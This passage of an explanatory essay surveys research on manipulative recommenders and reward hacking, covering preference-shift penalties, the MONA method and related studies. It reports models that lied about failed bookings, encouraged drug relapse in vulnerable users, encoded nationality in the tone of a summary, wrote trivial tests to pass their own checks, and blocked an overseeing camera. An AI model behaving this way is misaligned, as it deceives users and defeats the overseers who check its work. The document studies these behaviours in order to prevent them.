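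The forecast doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a few "safe shifts" and treat large departures from them as suspicious. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial tastes. Another is the "natural" shift, which is how tastes would change if the recommender picked items at random. Ideally, the natural shift would be how tastes develop in someone who could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

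They measure the distance from a safe shift as

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is their tastes at that time, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what their tastes would have been under the safe shift. Engagement is the product of an item and a set of tastes, so D is large when people engage with things they wouldn't otherwise have wanted.

In the outrage example at γ = 0.9, the outrage policy earns a discounted total of 6.6 clicks. Judged by the user's original tastes, the same items are worth 0.3 per step, or a discounted total of 3, so the discounted distance is 3.6. The varied mix is worth 5 whether judged by clicks or by the user's original tastes.

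The penalised recommender maximises ordinary engagement plus the engagement its chosen items would have earned under each safe shift. If the initial tastes are the only safe shift and both terms have equal weight, the varied mix scores 5 + 5 = 10 and outrage scores 6.6 + 3 = 9.6. The varied mix scores higher whenever the weight on the initial tastes is above 0.8.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users of a feed, who gradually adopted tastes that suited what it showed them. Some tastes also made users' choices more predictable, which made those users easier to engage. The first numerical column below shows actual engagement, and the next two show the value of the same items under each safe shift.

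| Policy | Engagement | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy got the most engagement, but the items users chose were worth almost nothing by their initial tastes. It pushed most users towards the same small range of tastes. The myopic policy pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

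The penalty cut the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30%, to slightly less than the plain myopic policy achieved. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalised policy's high total is also unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to maximise that total.

These policies learned directly from the simulated users. A real platform would have to train on its own estimated model of users, and doing so worked almost as well, with a true total of 15.52. However, the estimated model overestimated the totals of manipulative policies. When the researchers used it to train an unpenalised long-horizon policy, it put that policy's total at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the policies correctly, but a company using it to decide whether a recommender was safe enough to launch could badly underestimate the harm.

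Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would increase the system's reward, and they note that nobody had measured how much harmful influence on tastes occurs in practice. Their method also needs an accurate rule for how people choose. Clicks can help check this rule, but only partly, because nobody can observe a person's tastes directly.

### Language models that learn to manipulate in one step

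Manipulation can also arise over a short horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of only one or two turns. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training.

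Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to go back to drugs. When a flight booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, which led to better ratings because they couldn't see the error. In a two-turn task, it played down the risks of harmful actions so that users would go ahead, have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

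When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some tasks, but in the booking task it made the problem subtler, because the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

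Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result isn't evidence that long horizons are safe. Their main findings therefore came from short-term approval. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a real case of a similar fault, since that model was also trained partly on users' ratings.

Language models played the users, and the researchers designed the tasks so that bad behaviour would earn good ratings. Real people might object more often or notice the behaviour sooner. But the 2% result suggests that even if most people objected, the model would still learn to exploit the few who didn't.

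### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Some AI safety researchers see myopia as a safeguard, because a system that gains nothing from the future has no reason to influence it by manipulating people. "Myopic" can describe either how developers train a system or how the trained system makes decisions.

In myopic training, each action earns credit only for its immediate reward. This doesn't guarantee myopic cognition, in which the trained system itself ignores later consequences when it chooses. Developers train language models to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, yet the models produce coherent paragraphs. A system could also pick up long-term goals from its other training and pursue them even though the latest round gave it no reason to.

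Developers can partly check for myopic training by looking at how they assign rewards, but Krueger and colleagues' results show that they must also check for outer loops and misplaced credit. Myopic cognition is harder to establish because it depends on what the system has learned.

### MONA

Pure myopia would make many systems useless, since they would ignore every delayed benefit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the optimisation short-sighted and letting an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses the action that maximises

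rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The second is approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing the outcome. Later rewards never count towards earlier actions.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. A person may be unable to recognise such a plan even after seeing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards every step of a successful plan, whereas under MONA the early steps earn approval only if the overseer thinks they are a good idea.

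Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for MONA as for ordinary reinforcement learning:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well on them and badly on a separate, thorough set. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the thorough tests.
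- **Loan applications.** A model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.
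- **Blocking a camera.** In a small gridworld, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers built all three environments to make reward hacking possible. They also tried an auction environment, where they expected ordinary training to teach agents to collude. It didn't, so the researchers couldn't use the auctions to test whether MONA prevents collusion.

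### The cost of relying on an overseer

If approval equals the true long-run value of the state an action leads to, MONA's one-step agent acts optimally, like the one-step agent with correct values in take-or-keep. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval instead reflects what an expert could achieve from that state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

MONA usually earns less measured reward, because the agent doesn't learn good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and top players at first took for a blunder. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, where they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

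Performance also depends on how accurate the approval is. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the camera gridworld, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. A longer horizon made it more likely to block the camera, but even with large errors, the agent did the task properly at some intermediate horizon.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval in this gridworld with approval from small learned classifiers. In the original study's published data for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of episodes, while agents trained with MONA never hacked the reward and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

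An agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

Other work from 2026 suggests that reward hacking is still a problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports substantially more of it from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, than from the related DeepSeek-V3 on identical multi-step tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that longer tasks may worsen reward hacking, but leaves this for future work.

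### What MONA would do in a recommender

None of these studies applied MONA to a real recommender, though Heath suggests it as a possible use. In the example with clickbait and outrage, if an overseer subtracts 0.5 from the score of each, a one-step recommender gets 0.1 for clickbait, −0.2 for outrage and 0.5 for the varied mix, so it chooses the mix and avoids both harms.

But if the overseer's approval is a forecast of future clicks at γ = 0.9, the varied mix scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 and outrage scores 0.3 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.6. The one-step recommender now chooses outrage, as the long-horizon one does. MONA limits the system to plans the overseer approves of, and an overseer who wants engagement may approve of narrowing people's tastes.

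In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on measured results. They let a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scored its decision, and the agent learned to pass nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary. A platform that calculated approval from users' later activity could similarly reward influence that no overseer had noticed or understood.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, including most of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. If flattery earns a good rating immediately, a one-step agent will learn to flatter. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. But an overseer who approves videos in a feed one at a time could miss harm from repetition, which the European Commission accuses TikTok of causing.

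### What each approach protects

The approaches lead to different choices in the original example, where clickbait makes the user leave at once:

| Approach | Choice | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-step reward | Clickbait | Ignores users who leave |
| Long horizon, γ = 0.9 | Outrage | Rewards narrower tastes |
| Long horizon with equal weight on initial tastes | Varied mix | May block changes that people would welcome |
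| One-step reward with approval against both harms | Varied mix | Overseer may miss a harm or approve of it |

A penalty on preference shifts discourages departures from a particular path of tastes, whether accidental or deliberate. Choosing that path is difficult. Suppose the third item in the example is opera instead of outrage. A newcomer clicks on it 30% of the time at first, then grows to love it and clicks 70% of the time. These numbers are the same as for outrage, so the penalty blocks opera too, though the person might be glad to have discovered it.

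Using natural shifts as the baseline doesn't solve the problem. A random feed also influences people, and in Carroll and colleagues' simulation it moved users' tastes in the opposite direction from the engagement-maximising policies. Designers of side-effect penalties face a similar problem when they choose a baseline, but users, unlike a vase, can have views about whether they should change. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system that judged its recommendations by a fixed model of someone's tastes would serve that person badly once they developed a new interest on their own.

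Myopic optimisation doesn't need a baseline for users' tastes. Krueger and colleagues argue that removing the incentive to change people is often better than rewarding a system for keeping them the same, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. But removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidental shifts, such as those the myopic recommender caused in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. With MONA, preventing such shifts depends on an overseer who notices them and has a reason to object.
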